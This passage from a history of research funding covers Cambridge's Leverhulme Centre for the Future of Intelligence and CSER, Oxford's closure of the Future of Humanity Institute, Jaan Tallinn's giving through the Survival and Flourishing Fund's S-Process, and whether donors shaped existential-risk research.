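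Universities also bear some of the cost of academics' time. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), written for academics who want to bid in 2027, warns that the Trust pays for replacement teaching only for a centre's leaders, not for other senior researchers. The Trust covers up to a third of the leaders' time over three years, or one year's work in total. A director who gave a third of the working week to a centre for ten years would give more than three years' work, and the university would have to cover the difference.

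Glasgow also suggests a university add a free research studentship for every £1 million of the grant, and consider waiving fees for some international students and cutting its charges for facilities. It requires the departments involved to approve costings that show a loss of at least 10%. The Trust has not yet published its rules for 2027, so Glasgow assumes they will match those of earlier rounds. The terms in 2015 may have been easier, but most of these costs follow from the ban on overheads, which is unlikely to be new.

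A wealthy university can bear such losses more easily than a poor one, which favours Cambridge. But Dundee also won in 2015, so wealth was not the only factor.

### A hub and three spokes

The centre had its offices at Cambridge, the hub, and partner groups, or spokes, at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley. Price directed the research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the first priority was to hire a world-class executive director. The centre had no staff of its own at first and needed time to recruit. CFI launched in October 2016, ten months after the award, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected most research posts to begin only in April 2017.

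The spokes did more than carry out Cambridge's plan. Bostrom told the Oxford Martin School that the grant would let FHI expand its own research considerably. Neither the Trust nor Cambridge seems to have published how the four universities divided the money. An equal split would have given each of them £250,000 a year, more than a third of FHI's 2014 budget. Cambridge almost certainly took a larger share because it had to run the centre, but even a modest sum would have made a difference to an institute of FHI's size.

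Spokes also brought in knowledge that Cambridge lacked. In 2015 very few senior computer scientists took the long-term risks of AI seriously, and Russell was probably the best known of them. He was not going to leave California for a philosophy project in Cambridge, but with a spoke at Berkeley, CFI could work with him and benefit from his reputation without hiring him.

The disadvantage was that nobody was fully in charge. Bostrom was directing FHI and Ó hÉigeartaigh was running CSER, and together they led the Strategic AI Research Centre, which Musk funded. CFI promised to work closely with both centres. This made it easy to share ideas, but it makes it hard to tell which grant paid for which paper.

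Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the ten-year length of the grant would be among CFI's most important contributions, because it would help turn research on AI's future into a field where talented people could expect lasting careers. He was partly right. A director with ten years of funding can replace a researcher who leaves, take on a doctoral student without worrying whether the centre will survive, and drop a project that isn't working, but the researchers themselves were still on temporary contracts. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew this, and wrote that he and his colleagues would aim to add longer-lasting funding to the Trust's money.

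### The promised agenda

In 2015 CFI's founders described the new centre a little differently to different readers. Writing for FLI, whose readers cared about AI safety, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the "long-term safe and beneficial development of AI" would be at its core. He added that its remit would be broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence, and would include nearer-term problems such as lethal autonomous weapons.

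He reversed the emphasis in the university's press release, saying that CFI would place CSER's concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context", with themes such as different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology. The release covered both opportunities and challenges, in the short and long term. The Trust described the subject as the long-term impacts of AI.

These accounts don't contradict one another, and most applicants adjust their emphasis to their audience. But the accounts were broad enough that researchers could find a place at CFI whether they worked on keeping superintelligent machines under control or had no interest in superintelligence.

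### The projects that followed

CFI started with about ten projects. Writing for the European Philosophy of Science Association, Price explained that each had an academic leader and that most employed one or more postdoctoral researchers. He gave several examples:

- how to align AI reliably with human values
- how to make machine learning systems fair, trustworthy and interpretable, so that people can understand their decisions
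- AI and democracy
- the narratives that people bring to their thinking about AI

The work on aligning AI with human values comes closest to the core that Ó hÉigeartaigh had promised. Interpretability matters to alignment too, since it is easier to trust a machine's goals if people can see how it reaches its decisions. It also matters to someone refused a loan by a bank's software, so the same project could serve both the long-term agenda and a more immediate one.

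Democracy and narratives lie further from the core, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had named neither as a theme in 2015. There is still a case for both. If people mainly imagine AI as a murderous robot, they may fear the wrong machines and ignore the ones that matter, and governments may write rules for that imagined threat. CFI's narratives researchers later won their own grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the kind of extra funding that the Trust wanted its centres to find.

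CFI later grouped its projects into larger programmes on kinds of intelligence, trust and society, narratives and justice, and the long-term future and responsible development of AI. The work on justice dealt with who benefits from AI and who is left out. In 2020 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of CFI argued that films, stock pictures and voice assistants mostly portray intelligent machines as white, and that this affects whom people imagine as having intelligence and power. Their claim is about the present and does not depend on anyone ever building a superintelligent machine.

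The programme on kinds of intelligence followed more clearly from the original plan, because the 2015 press release had mentioned the theme. Its researchers compared machines with animals. In 2019 they and colleagues at Imperial ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs controlled a simulated creature that had to find food in an arena. The tasks, such as getting around a barrier or remembering where food had gone after it dropped out of sight, were based on psychologists' experiments with animals. Entrants did not see the tests in advance, so a program could not succeed by practising them.

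Tests of this kind bear on a weak point in the argument that AI could threaten humanity's survival. People who warn about superintelligence often talk as if intelligence were one quantity, so that a machine could simply have more of it than a person. Animal behaviour suggests otherwise, since a crow can solve some problems that a much larger-brained animal cannot. Similarly, a program can beat every human at chess without being able to find its way around a box. If intelligence is a set of separate abilities, "smarter than human" needs a more careful definition, which these tests can help to provide.

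Some researchers tried to connect near and distant concerns. Jess Whittlestone led a project on "mid-term" AI at both CFI and CSER, according to the University of Cambridge. She asked how advances short of human-level AI might have extreme and long-lasting effects on society, and what people could do about them now. Effects on that scale interested CSER's founders, and her question didn't depend on predictions about superintelligence. For the first six to twelve months, she planned to develop a research agenda and test methods that combine technical expertise with the views of a wide range of people.

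In its 2015 plan, CFI promised to be broad and to have long-term safety at its core. It kept the first promise more fully than the second, and long-term safety became one strand among several. The structure of the grant may explain much of this. Ten posts shared among ten projects at four universities come to about one researcher per project, and every project had a leader with their own interests. Under these conditions, a centre's agenda is more or less the sum of what its members want to do. Price also saw the projects as a way to draw researchers from many fields into a new community, which gave him a reason to welcome philosophers, psychologists and literary scholars whose questions were some distance from his own.

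When Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the proposal in 2015, most of the harm AI could do still lay in the future. Over the next few years, arguments about biased software, facial recognition and political advertising became common, and it would have been odd for a centre on the future of AI to stay out of them. Meanwhile, technical safety work could get funding from Open Philanthropy and AI companies, which would not have funded research on robots in fiction.

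### The five-year review

The Trust reviews all its research centres after five years. This review is the one formal point at which the Trust could have judged whether CFI's programmes matched its bid. It would have fallen around the end of 2020 if counted from the award, or in the autumn of 2021 if counted from the launch. Neither the Trust nor CFI seems to have published the outcome.

The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021* (2021) gives some idea of how much depended on the five-year review. When a charity promises a grant over several years and the later payments depend on the recipient's performance, it should not record those payments as spent until the recipient has met the conditions. The trustees decided that the review was not such a condition, so they record the full grant when they award it, and their auditors accepted the accounts. This treatment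 suggests that the trustees expected centres to pass the review, though it doesn't prove that they had no power to stop the payments.

The same accounts make it unlikely that the Trust cancelled the rest of CFI's grant in those years. Cancelling it halfway through would have meant reversing about £5 million of spending already recorded. The Trust's adjustments to earlier grants, across all its schemes, totalled only £2.6 million in 2020 and £1.6 million in 2021. These are net figures, so additions to some grants could hide part of a cut to another. But CFI was still operating after 2021, and the simplest explanation is that it passed.

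It is less clear what the reviewers looked for. The closest guide is how the Trust grades final reports. It compares the results with the ambitions in the original bid, paying particular attention to the broad findings and to publications. It sets no numerical targets because the work it supports is so varied. CFI would probably have met this standard. It had promised to develop a new interdisciplinary field, and by 2021 it had researchers from a wide range of disciplines and was publishing papers steadily. The Trust had never asked for mostly research on superintelligence, though a reviewer who expected that might have been disappointed.

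The Trust was fairly generous to its grant holders in these years. During the pandemic it set aside up to £10 million to help them with additional costs, and it had committed £5.3 million of this by the end of 2021. In November 2021 it also chose three new centres, none of them about AI. One of these, on life in the universe, was Cambridge's second Leverhulme centre.

A good review would not have given CFI more time. With five years left, a director can offer one more set of three-year contracts, then only two-year ones.

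## What happened when the first money ran out, 2018 to 2026

CSER had to replace a large grant long before CFI did. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) grant that paid for its first five postdoctoral researchers ended in September 2018, and the centre reorganised at about the same time. Catherine Rhodes became executive director. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on as co-director and took over AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme CSER runs jointly with CFI. They wrote on CSER's behalf that it had gone from a "start-up" research group to an established one.

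### CSER's later funders

CSER was better known by then but still depended on temporary funding. Rhodes and Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked ten funders by name. Seven were the Isaac Newton Trust, TWCF, three other foundations (Blavatnik, Hauser-Raspe and Grantham, an environmental funder), an investment firm called Ahren Innovation Capital, and a private donor, Luke Ding. The other three had links to Jaan Tallinn. He had co-founded FLI, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had distributed his money.

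| Funder | Date | What the money was for | Sum, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Newton Trust, with matching donors | 2019–2024 | Continuing and expanding CSER's research programmes | – |
| Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations, FLI, BERI, Ahren, Luke Ding | Around 2019 | Unclear | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Late 2019 and early 2021 | Probably general support | Over $200,000 in total |
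| TWCF | December 2019 to November 2022 | A project on global risk | $1,606,435 |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2024 | One researcher's project on testing AI agents | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Late 2024 | General support for AI: Futures and Responsibility | $280,000 |

The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* gives the $200,000 as a total up to June 2022, which is about the same as Tallinn's opening gift ten years earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published awards are nearly all for general support, so CSER could probably spend this money as it liked. The Isaac Newton Trust's grant also sounds fairly broad, though its exact terms are unclear.

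The Open Philanthropy award was much narrower. In April 2024 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced that Alexandru Marcoci, one of its researchers, had won funding from a programme on how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy had chosen the subject before anyone at the centre applied. Awards like this keep a researcher employed and may produce good work, but they don't pay for a director or an administrator.

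The published sums are too small to cover all of CSER's costs. The centre at one point had fourteen full-time staff, who would cost £840,000 a year at £60,000 each, the figure used earlier for a postdoctoral researcher. TWCF's second grant averaged about £420,000 a year, so CSER must have found the other half elsewhere, even before paying for workshops and travel. That money most likely came from the Isaac Newton Trust and the matching donors, but their grant was due to end in 2024 and TWCF's had ended in 2022. It is hard to find anything of similar size that replaced them.

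CSER has nevertheless survived. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* listed 18 members in August 2026. The list may be out of date, because it still describes Managing Extreme Technological Risk, whose grant ended in 2018, as a current project. Eight members are research associates or senior research associates, posts that usually depend on grants. Only one has the title of assistant professor, in global risk and resilience. Assistant professors are often part of the university's ordinary teaching staff, so this post may be a sign that Cambridge itself has begun to pay for the subject.

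### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

In 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brings together CSER, CFI and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI. According to CSER, the institute supports research and teaching on how technology changes societies and the environment.

In a shared institute, the three centres can use the same administrators, so a gap between grants at one does less damage. A university can also more easily create a permanent post in an institute with a broad subject than in a centre that studies human extinction. Teaching may help most, because it brings in the students and fees that a new field usually lacks.

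Cambridge may not have taken over the centres' salaries, because an umbrella institute can be mainly an administrative grouping whose centres still raise their own money. It is hard to establish how much the university contributes to this institute, or what state the institute's finances were in by late 2026.

### The end of CFI's ten years

The Leverhulme Trust gave CFI £10 million for what Ó hÉigeartaigh described as a ten-year centre, so the grant has ended or soon will. If the ten years ran from the award, they ended in December 2025. If they ran from the launch, they end in October 2026. If the Trust counted from the date when most researchers were due to start, the money could last until spring 2027. The exact date depends on the grant agreement, which does not seem to be public, but CSER's own history dates the ten-year centre from 2016, so 2026 is the best guess.

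In August 2026 the Centre for Science and Policy still described CFI as funded by the Leverhulme grant and listed early-career researchers among its members. That description may be years old, because it names the Oxford Martin School as CFI's partner at Oxford and does not mention that FHI, whose director had led the Oxford group, had closed two years earlier.

It is difficult to find any announcement of replacement funding or any list of posts that ended with the grant. This is weak evidence either way, because universities rarely announce that a temporary contract has expired and often wait to announce a new grant until both sides have signed. But if the rule against follow-on grants applied to CFI's round, as it did to the next, CFI can't simply have asked the Trust to continue its funding.

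Replacing £1 million a year is difficult because even a few permanent posts require a large endowment. At a 5% yield, the rate that James Martin's gift to Oxford seemed to imply, a salary of £60,000 needs an endowment of £1.2 million. Ten such posts would need £12 million, which is more than the Trust gave CFI for the whole decade. Covering overheads as well would require more.

CFI has some other income. It shares the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme with CSER, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $280,000 helped both centres. Its researchers have also won project grants, such as TWCF's for the study of AI narratives. Either grant would pay for a few people for a year or two. To keep ten posts, CFI would need several such grants at once, which is roughly how CSER has had to fund itself since 2018.

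### Oxford closes FHI

FHI did not close for lack of donors. In 2018 the Oxford Martin School announced £13.3 million in new funding for the institute, about three times what FHI had raised from Martin, Amlin and private individuals in its first decade. Open Philanthropy became its biggest donor. FHI took on more researchers, ran a programme for young scholars, and put desks in every available space.

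The trouble at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) came from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged administratively. According to FHI, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

A hiring freeze is especially damaging to an institute that runs on temporary grants. A department with permanent staff can go several years without recruiting, but everyone at FHI had a temporary contract, so people left constantly and the institute could not replace them. The faculty occasionally lifted the freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who ran operations and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. Ough reports that the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction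 of her hours.

FHI sometimes could not take money that a donor had already offered. Early in the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to the whole world and to a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the larger project never happened. FHI's staff measured this kind of administrative work in "Oxfords". One Oxford was the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account.

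### Why the faculty lost patience

Nearly all the detailed accounts of the closure come from people who worked at FHI. In the institute's last report, Anders Sandberg wrote of a "gradual suffocation". The Oxford Times quoted this phrase alongside Nick Bostrom's "death by bureaucracy". Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the freezes were meant to throttle FHI's work, and several also said relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to be interviewed. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute.

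Some of FHI's people put part of the blame on the institute, and their testimony is more convincing because it goes against their interest. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that in his time being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Staff used Gmail when the university wanted Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty went on paying for it. Each of these is trivial, but an administrator who dealt with all of them would probably not have been keen to help with the next unusual request.

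Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme for young scholars, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. He had meant the letter for colleagues and a few allies, but it reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back administratively by about a year. As Cherwell noted, FHI's staff admitted in their final report that they had not put enough effort into university politics.

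Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty cared about publishing in prestigious journals and being cited by other scholars, while FHI cared about ideas that could improve the world. Bostrom complained that the faculty thought in terms of hiring somebody to teach ancient philosophy for forty years and then hiring a successor. He wanted to recruit quickly and change subjects when something more important came up. By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers.

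The faculty probably had a practical grievance as well, since its staff also had to deal with those 308 emails. If FHI's donors paid little towards overheads, as many charities do, each new grant gave the faculty's administrators more work without paying for more administrators. Bostrom says the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. That is believable, but if the university had no other objection, it could presumably have asked FHI's donors to pay for the extra capacity.

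Bostrom's suspension may also have hastened FHI's closure. In January 2023 he published and apologised for an email from 1996 in which he made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. While suspended, he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director. The email cannot explain the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier, and the university told Bostrom that the email had played no part in the closure. But the suspension left FHI without its director when it most needed him to negotiate.

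### What donors could not buy for FHI

FHI could not employ anyone itself, however much money it had, because it was part of Oxford and had no legal existence of its own. The university signed its grants, employed its researchers and set their pay. This arrangement helped a great deal in 2005, when Bostrom had an idea but no administration, just as CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre, later helped CSER. It also meant that Oxford could stop the institute's work without touching its money.

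FHI tried to use its donors' influence by asking Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. According to FHI's staff, the request was badly received. Universities usually listen to large donors, but this request would in effect have exempted one institute from rules that applied to everyone else. If the vice-chancellor had agreed, other institutes with rich donors would have had reason to ask for the same.

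Bostrom's senior colleagues discussed several ways out. He could have kept charge of the research while a chief executive ran everything else. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the Faculty of Physics, or left the university altogether. The move to Physics got as far as talks, which some FHI staff suspect the philosophers of sabotaging, though Ough offers no proof. Leaving was the only option that did not need Oxford's agreement, but the staff were reluctant to give up their connection with the university. Bostrom has since said he wishes he had pulled the plug in 2019 or 2020.

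The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty as FHI and also studied very large questions, was still running when Ough wrote in late 2024. He describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. So the faculty could tolerate an institute of this kind, as long as its work looked enough like philosophy.

Research on AI's future suffered less than the institute did. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as FHI's AI governance programme, left Oxford and became an independent organisation that could hire as it pleased. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. A year after FHI closed, Tallinn's money was going to both organisations.

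### Tallinn's five-year pledge

While Oxford was restricting what FHI could accept, Tallinn was giving away far more than before. He made a public pledge for 2020 to 2024. In at least 2021 and 2024, he promised to give 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. In 2021 that price was $718.11, which committed him to $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million (Tallinn 2022, *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*). In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which committed him to $42 million, and he funded $51 million of grants plus $2 million for administration and software (Tallinn 2025, *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*).

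The formula made his giving rise with his wealth, assuming he held much of it in cryptocurrency. Because it used the lowest price of the year, he would never have to sell for less than the price that set his promise. Charities had less certainty, since nobody could know in January what that price would be. Still, this was much better than in 2012, when outsiders would not have known what to expect.

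Tallinn's pledge ended with 2024, and he does not seem to have made another, but he said his philanthropy would continue. He had already made over $4 million of grants in the first three months of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's main round. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for the end of his giving, in case advanced AI arrived soon, he said he had none. He was quite uncertain when it would arrive, and said that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

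### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

Tallinn used to choose most recipients himself. He now delegates much of the work to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which invites about a dozen people each year to act as Recommenders. The fund's method is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and an earlier notice from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describe it in roughly these steps:

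1. Each Recommender states how valuable it would be to give each applicant a first sum of money, then a further sum, and so on. The value normally falls as the grant grows.
2. The Recommenders discuss the applications and change their figures.
3. Tallinn states in the same way how valuable it would be to let each Recommender allocate more of his money.
4. An algorithm goes round the Recommenders in turn and gives the next portion of money to whichever applicant that Recommender values most at that point.
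5. Tallinn looks at the result and makes final adjustments.

Taking turns can change which projects get funded. Suppose there is money for two grants, and two Recommenders each give six marks out of ten to a forecasting website and to a policy group. One gives ten to a strange new project, and the other gives it zero. A panel that averaged the marks would rank the strange project last, with five, and fund the other two. If the Recommenders take turns, the one who gave the strange project ten funds it, and the other funds the website or the policy group.

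CSER's bid to the European Research Council failed in the final round, perhaps because a panel had to agree that existential risk deserved money more than established subjects did. In the S-Process, an applicant can get money if just one Recommender is enthusiastic, provided Tallinn has enough confidence in that Recommender. The fund says that it favours things that at least one Recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. It does include an average as an extra, artificial Recommender, but this accounted for only about a tenth of the money in 2025.

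The danger is that one enthusiast may be wrong. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, and in 2025 at least two disowned a $667,000 recommendation for a company called Ovelle Bio, but they could not block it. Tallinn can block a grant because he makes the final adjustments, and he may also fund things that the process rejected. This method is still more careful than his approach in 2009, when he read an argument alone and looked for the flaw.

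Applicants in a hurry can also get a small grant in advance of the full round, which takes six to eight months. Trusted people whom the fund calls Speculators, who have included Scott Aaronson, can approve these grants, and most arrive within a month.

### Matching, once again

In 2025 the fund added matching pledges, under which Tallinn promises money only if the recipient raises some from other donors. These made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended that year. Tallinn called them an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because the fund's money had become "ridiculously contested".

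James Martin's 2009 challenge had a similar purpose but stricter terms, because nobody could get his money without an outside donor. Tallinn's applicants can decline a matching pledge or choose how much he gives for each outside dollar, from 25 cents to four dollars. The algorithm gives a higher score to those who accept matching, because it counts the outside money as part of the grant's effect.

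The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, for a pledge of $696,000. To collect all of it, the centre had to raise almost $2.8 million elsewhere by the end of September 2026. An organisation with several large donors can take on such a target and benefit from it. A new group with no other supporters would have to choose a high rate or none. Letting groups choose their rate is better for newcomers than Martin's rule, but both favour groups that other people already want to fund.

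### How much still reaches universities

Little of the money recommended in 2025 was for universities. The published list, which contains most but not all of the recommendations, includes $311,000 for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, $170,000 for a laboratory at Cornell and $101,000 for a group at Toronto. Together these come to $582,000, under 2% of the total. Cambridge is not on the list, although Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of that year's Recommenders.

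Universities' share had been larger the year before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists about $1.5 million in recommended grants to nine universities, or 8% of the round's $19.4 million. This included the $280,000 for AI: Futures and Responsibility at Cambridge and $252,000 for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

The change probably has a lot to do with how Tallinn divides his Recommenders. Half of them sit on a main panel. Three others, whom the fund calls the Fairness Track, judge whether a project uses AI to "empower the disempowered", and another three look for projects that protect freedom. In 2024 the fairness Recommenders accounted for about three-quarters of the money for universities, including most of Cambridge's $280,000. The main panel gave Cambridge nothing. In 2025 the fairness Recommenders' share of the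 whole round fell from 13% to 5%. The freedom Recommenders allocated almost $14 million that year, several times what the fund had expected, but only $48,000 of it went to universities.

Tallinn once hoped that people drawn to CSER by less exotic dangers would stay because of superintelligent machines. But by 2024, the Cambridge programme closest to his own concerns was receiving his money mainly through people he had asked to think about fairness.

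These percentages leave out some money that helps university researchers indirectly. In 2025 BERI was to receive $141,000 for its collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. An outside charity that pays for staff or equipment can spare a university group some of the paperwork that wore FHI down.

Most of the fund's recipients do not need a university. A group without charitable status can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money and keeps the accounts on the group's behalf. In 2025 one sponsor, Ashgro, handled all or part of the money for eight projects on the fund's list, doing some of what CRASSH had done for CSER in 2013. A fiscal sponsor has no philosophy faculty that might object to the research, but it also cannot offer doctoral students or a professor's name on a grant application.

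When asked why a European gave so much money in the United States, Tallinn said that was where the options were. He said it was also partly habit, because when he first took up the subject, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, apart from some people at FHI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells past recipients that they must submit a new application, that the Recommenders change every round, and that earlier awards do not guarantee another. Cambridge won $280,000 in 2024 but nothing in 2025, though the programme may not have applied, or Ó hÉigeartaigh may have kept it out while he was judging others. A centre that employs people on three-year contracts can hardly build its budget on a grant that it might get every other year, whereas Leverhulme's funding had been far larger and had come for ten years at a time.

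Tallinn's total for 2025 is harder to establish than his total for 2024, because some of the $34.9 million the fund expected to distribute from that year's round depended on matching, and he also gives money outside the round. By 2026 he had helped to direct about $150 million through the fund to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

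The fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It added separate competitions on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth $2 million to $4 million, and let universities submit several applications if each came from a different laboratory or project. CSER could plausibly apply for climate money as well as AI money. The fund expected to announce the main results in September 2026 and the others by the end of November, so the amount going to universities that year is not yet known.

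## Whether the donors shaped the research

The four main early donors to the Cambridge centres gave on very different terms. In the table, "not public" means that no agreement or rule from the time is available. Any later rule is given in brackets, though it may not have applied to the early grants.

| | Tallinn's seed gift | Musk, through FLI | TWCF's first grant to CSER | Leverhulme's grant to CFI |
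|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | The founders, including Tallinn | Applicants, within AI safety | Applicants | Applicants, outside medicine |
| Length | Not public | Up to three years, mostly as one-year grants | Three years | Up to ten years |
| Limits on spending | Not public | Overheads up to 15% | Not public (now 15% for overheads) | Not public (2018: no overheads) |
| Reporting | Not public | To FLI, details not public | Not public | Five-year review (now also annual reports) |
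| Credit or disclaimer | Not public | Not public | Credit and disclaimer on CSER's project page | The Trust's name in the centre's name |
| Renewal | Not public | Not public | Not public, but a second grant followed | Not public (2018: normally none) |

Tallinn's column is almost empty because he gave as a private individual to a project he was helping to found. Outsiders can't rule out a secret condition, though an empty cell isn't evidence of one. Most of the evidence about influence therefore has to come from what the researchers went on to do and what people have said about it.

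### Instruction, selection and self-censorship

A donor can steer research by telling researchers what to study, what to conclude or what to leave out. Evidence of this would be a contract clause that lets the donor approve publications, a letter giving such instructions, or a paper that changed after the donor complained. Nobody seems to have produced such evidence for CSER or CFI. TWCF now requires grantees to ask before dropping a promised output, but the grantees proposed those outputs themselves. FLI limited its competition to AI safety, but it did so openly, and researchers who disliked the limit didn't have to apply.

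Tallinn's influence is harder to check. In 2018 he complained that in respectable company the weirdest thing anyone could say about AI was that it might cause unemployment. He tried to get further by describing AI as an environmental risk, reasoning that people die quickly if the temperature changes by a hundred degrees and that a machine has no reason to keep the planet comfortable. He thought countries that would never agree about human rights might agree about that. If Tallinn had been instructing CSER, its work ought to resemble this message more than it does. The papers on supervolcanoes and chemical weapons that it produced with TWCF's money suggest that its researchers followed their own interests.

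A donor can shape a field without giving any instructions, by funding people who already agree with him. Each of them can sincerely say what they would have said anyway, while the field as a whole leans towards the donor's opinion because people who disagree have no salaries. Showing this would require comparing the views of successful and rejected applicants. FLI's competition comes closest to providing that evidence, because Open Philanthropy published an account of how one adviser, Dario Amodei, had probably got ten proposals through the first round by himself. There is no list of people Tallinn turned down, but he has said that he looked for people who shared his aims, so selection is more or less his stated method.

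Some donor influence was probably unavoidable. In their handbook chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff point out that the first funders of AI safety had no specialised courses, university programmes or past successes to go by. They had to back people who lacked the usual signs of credibility. A donor in that position has to judge for himself whether an applicant's reasoning is sound, and can easily mistake agreement with his own views for sound reasoning. Leverhulme was in a different position because its reviewers compared bids on almost any subject and the Trust had no known opinion about AI.

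Self-censorship is the hardest of the three to detect. A researcher drops a topic or softens a criticism because a potential funder of their next contract might take offence. The donor does nothing and may never find out. Good evidence would include testimony from people who held back, or early drafts to compare with the published versions. Another sign would be that researchers with permanent jobs criticised donors while those on short contracts did not.

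A lack of criticism proves very little, because it would also occur if there were nothing to criticise. This came up in an online argument about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers and that supplies much of the funding for AI safety. A defender of the movement asked which critics had suffered for speaking out, apart from one well-known case. The critics answered that there would be few examples if fear stopped people from publishing, which is true but makes their claim almost impossible to refute.

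The table gives some idea of where donors were most likely to have influenced research. If CFI accepted rules like those of 2018, its researchers could not expect a second grant from Leverhulme, so they had little reason to flatter the Trust except to pass its five-year review. CSER could hope for more money from TWCF, and received it. Tallinn gave more to people he thought had done well, and most of FLI's multi-year grantees received their money one year at a time. By this reasoning, researchers had the most reason to avoid displeasing their donors if they relied on Tallinn or on Open Philanthropy, which became FHI's biggest donor.

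### A critique from inside the institutes

The well-known case involved two people in roughly that position. In December 2021 Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the field that employed them. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER, and both were at an early stage of their careers. Their paper is mostly about ideas, but it contains an argument about donors, which goes roughly like this:

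1. One set of ideas, which they call the techno-utopian approach, dominates the study of existential risk.
2. Few people in the world share those ideas.
3. The field depends on very rich donors, who often advise it as well, and the ideas appeal to some of the most important of them.
4. The ideas affect which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend.
5. A small and wealthy group therefore has too much influence over decisions that concern everyone.

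The techno-utopian approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists value enhancing human beings until they become more than human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so an extra happy person counts as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that, for some decisions at least, the effects on the far future matter most. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp give an example of where this leads. If humanity lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but made no major technological progress, that would count as an existential catastrophe under Nick Bostrom's original definition, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

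To show that these ideas dominate, they counted citations in May 2021. Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 between them, while one of the few papers to propose an alternative framework had 24. They admit the comparison is imperfect, and the alternative was much newer. It is unlikely that any donor dictated the ideas, because Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, three years before James Martin's gift created FHI. Money may still explain why Bostrom's version spread, since it gave him an institute, colleagues and years to write.

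The claim fits Oxford much better than Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp also cite an alternative from 2018, in which a group including Martin Rees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh sorted global catastrophes by the critical system under threat, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent it. Cremer and Kemp object that none of the alternatives includes a new definition of existential risk, but the 2018 work shows that people at CSER could depart from Bostrom's approach with the founders' help.

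Cremer and Kemp have better evidence that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family to which utilitarianism belongs, and total utilitarians must be a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp think it is risky to rely on a single unusual set of values when so much is uncertain, though they don't claim that an idea is false because it is unpopular. People can worry about extinction without holding those values. Huw Price's argument, for example, doesn't depend on the number of happy people who might live in a billion years. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories condemn extinction, which is why they want to separate the study of extinction from the question of which future is best.

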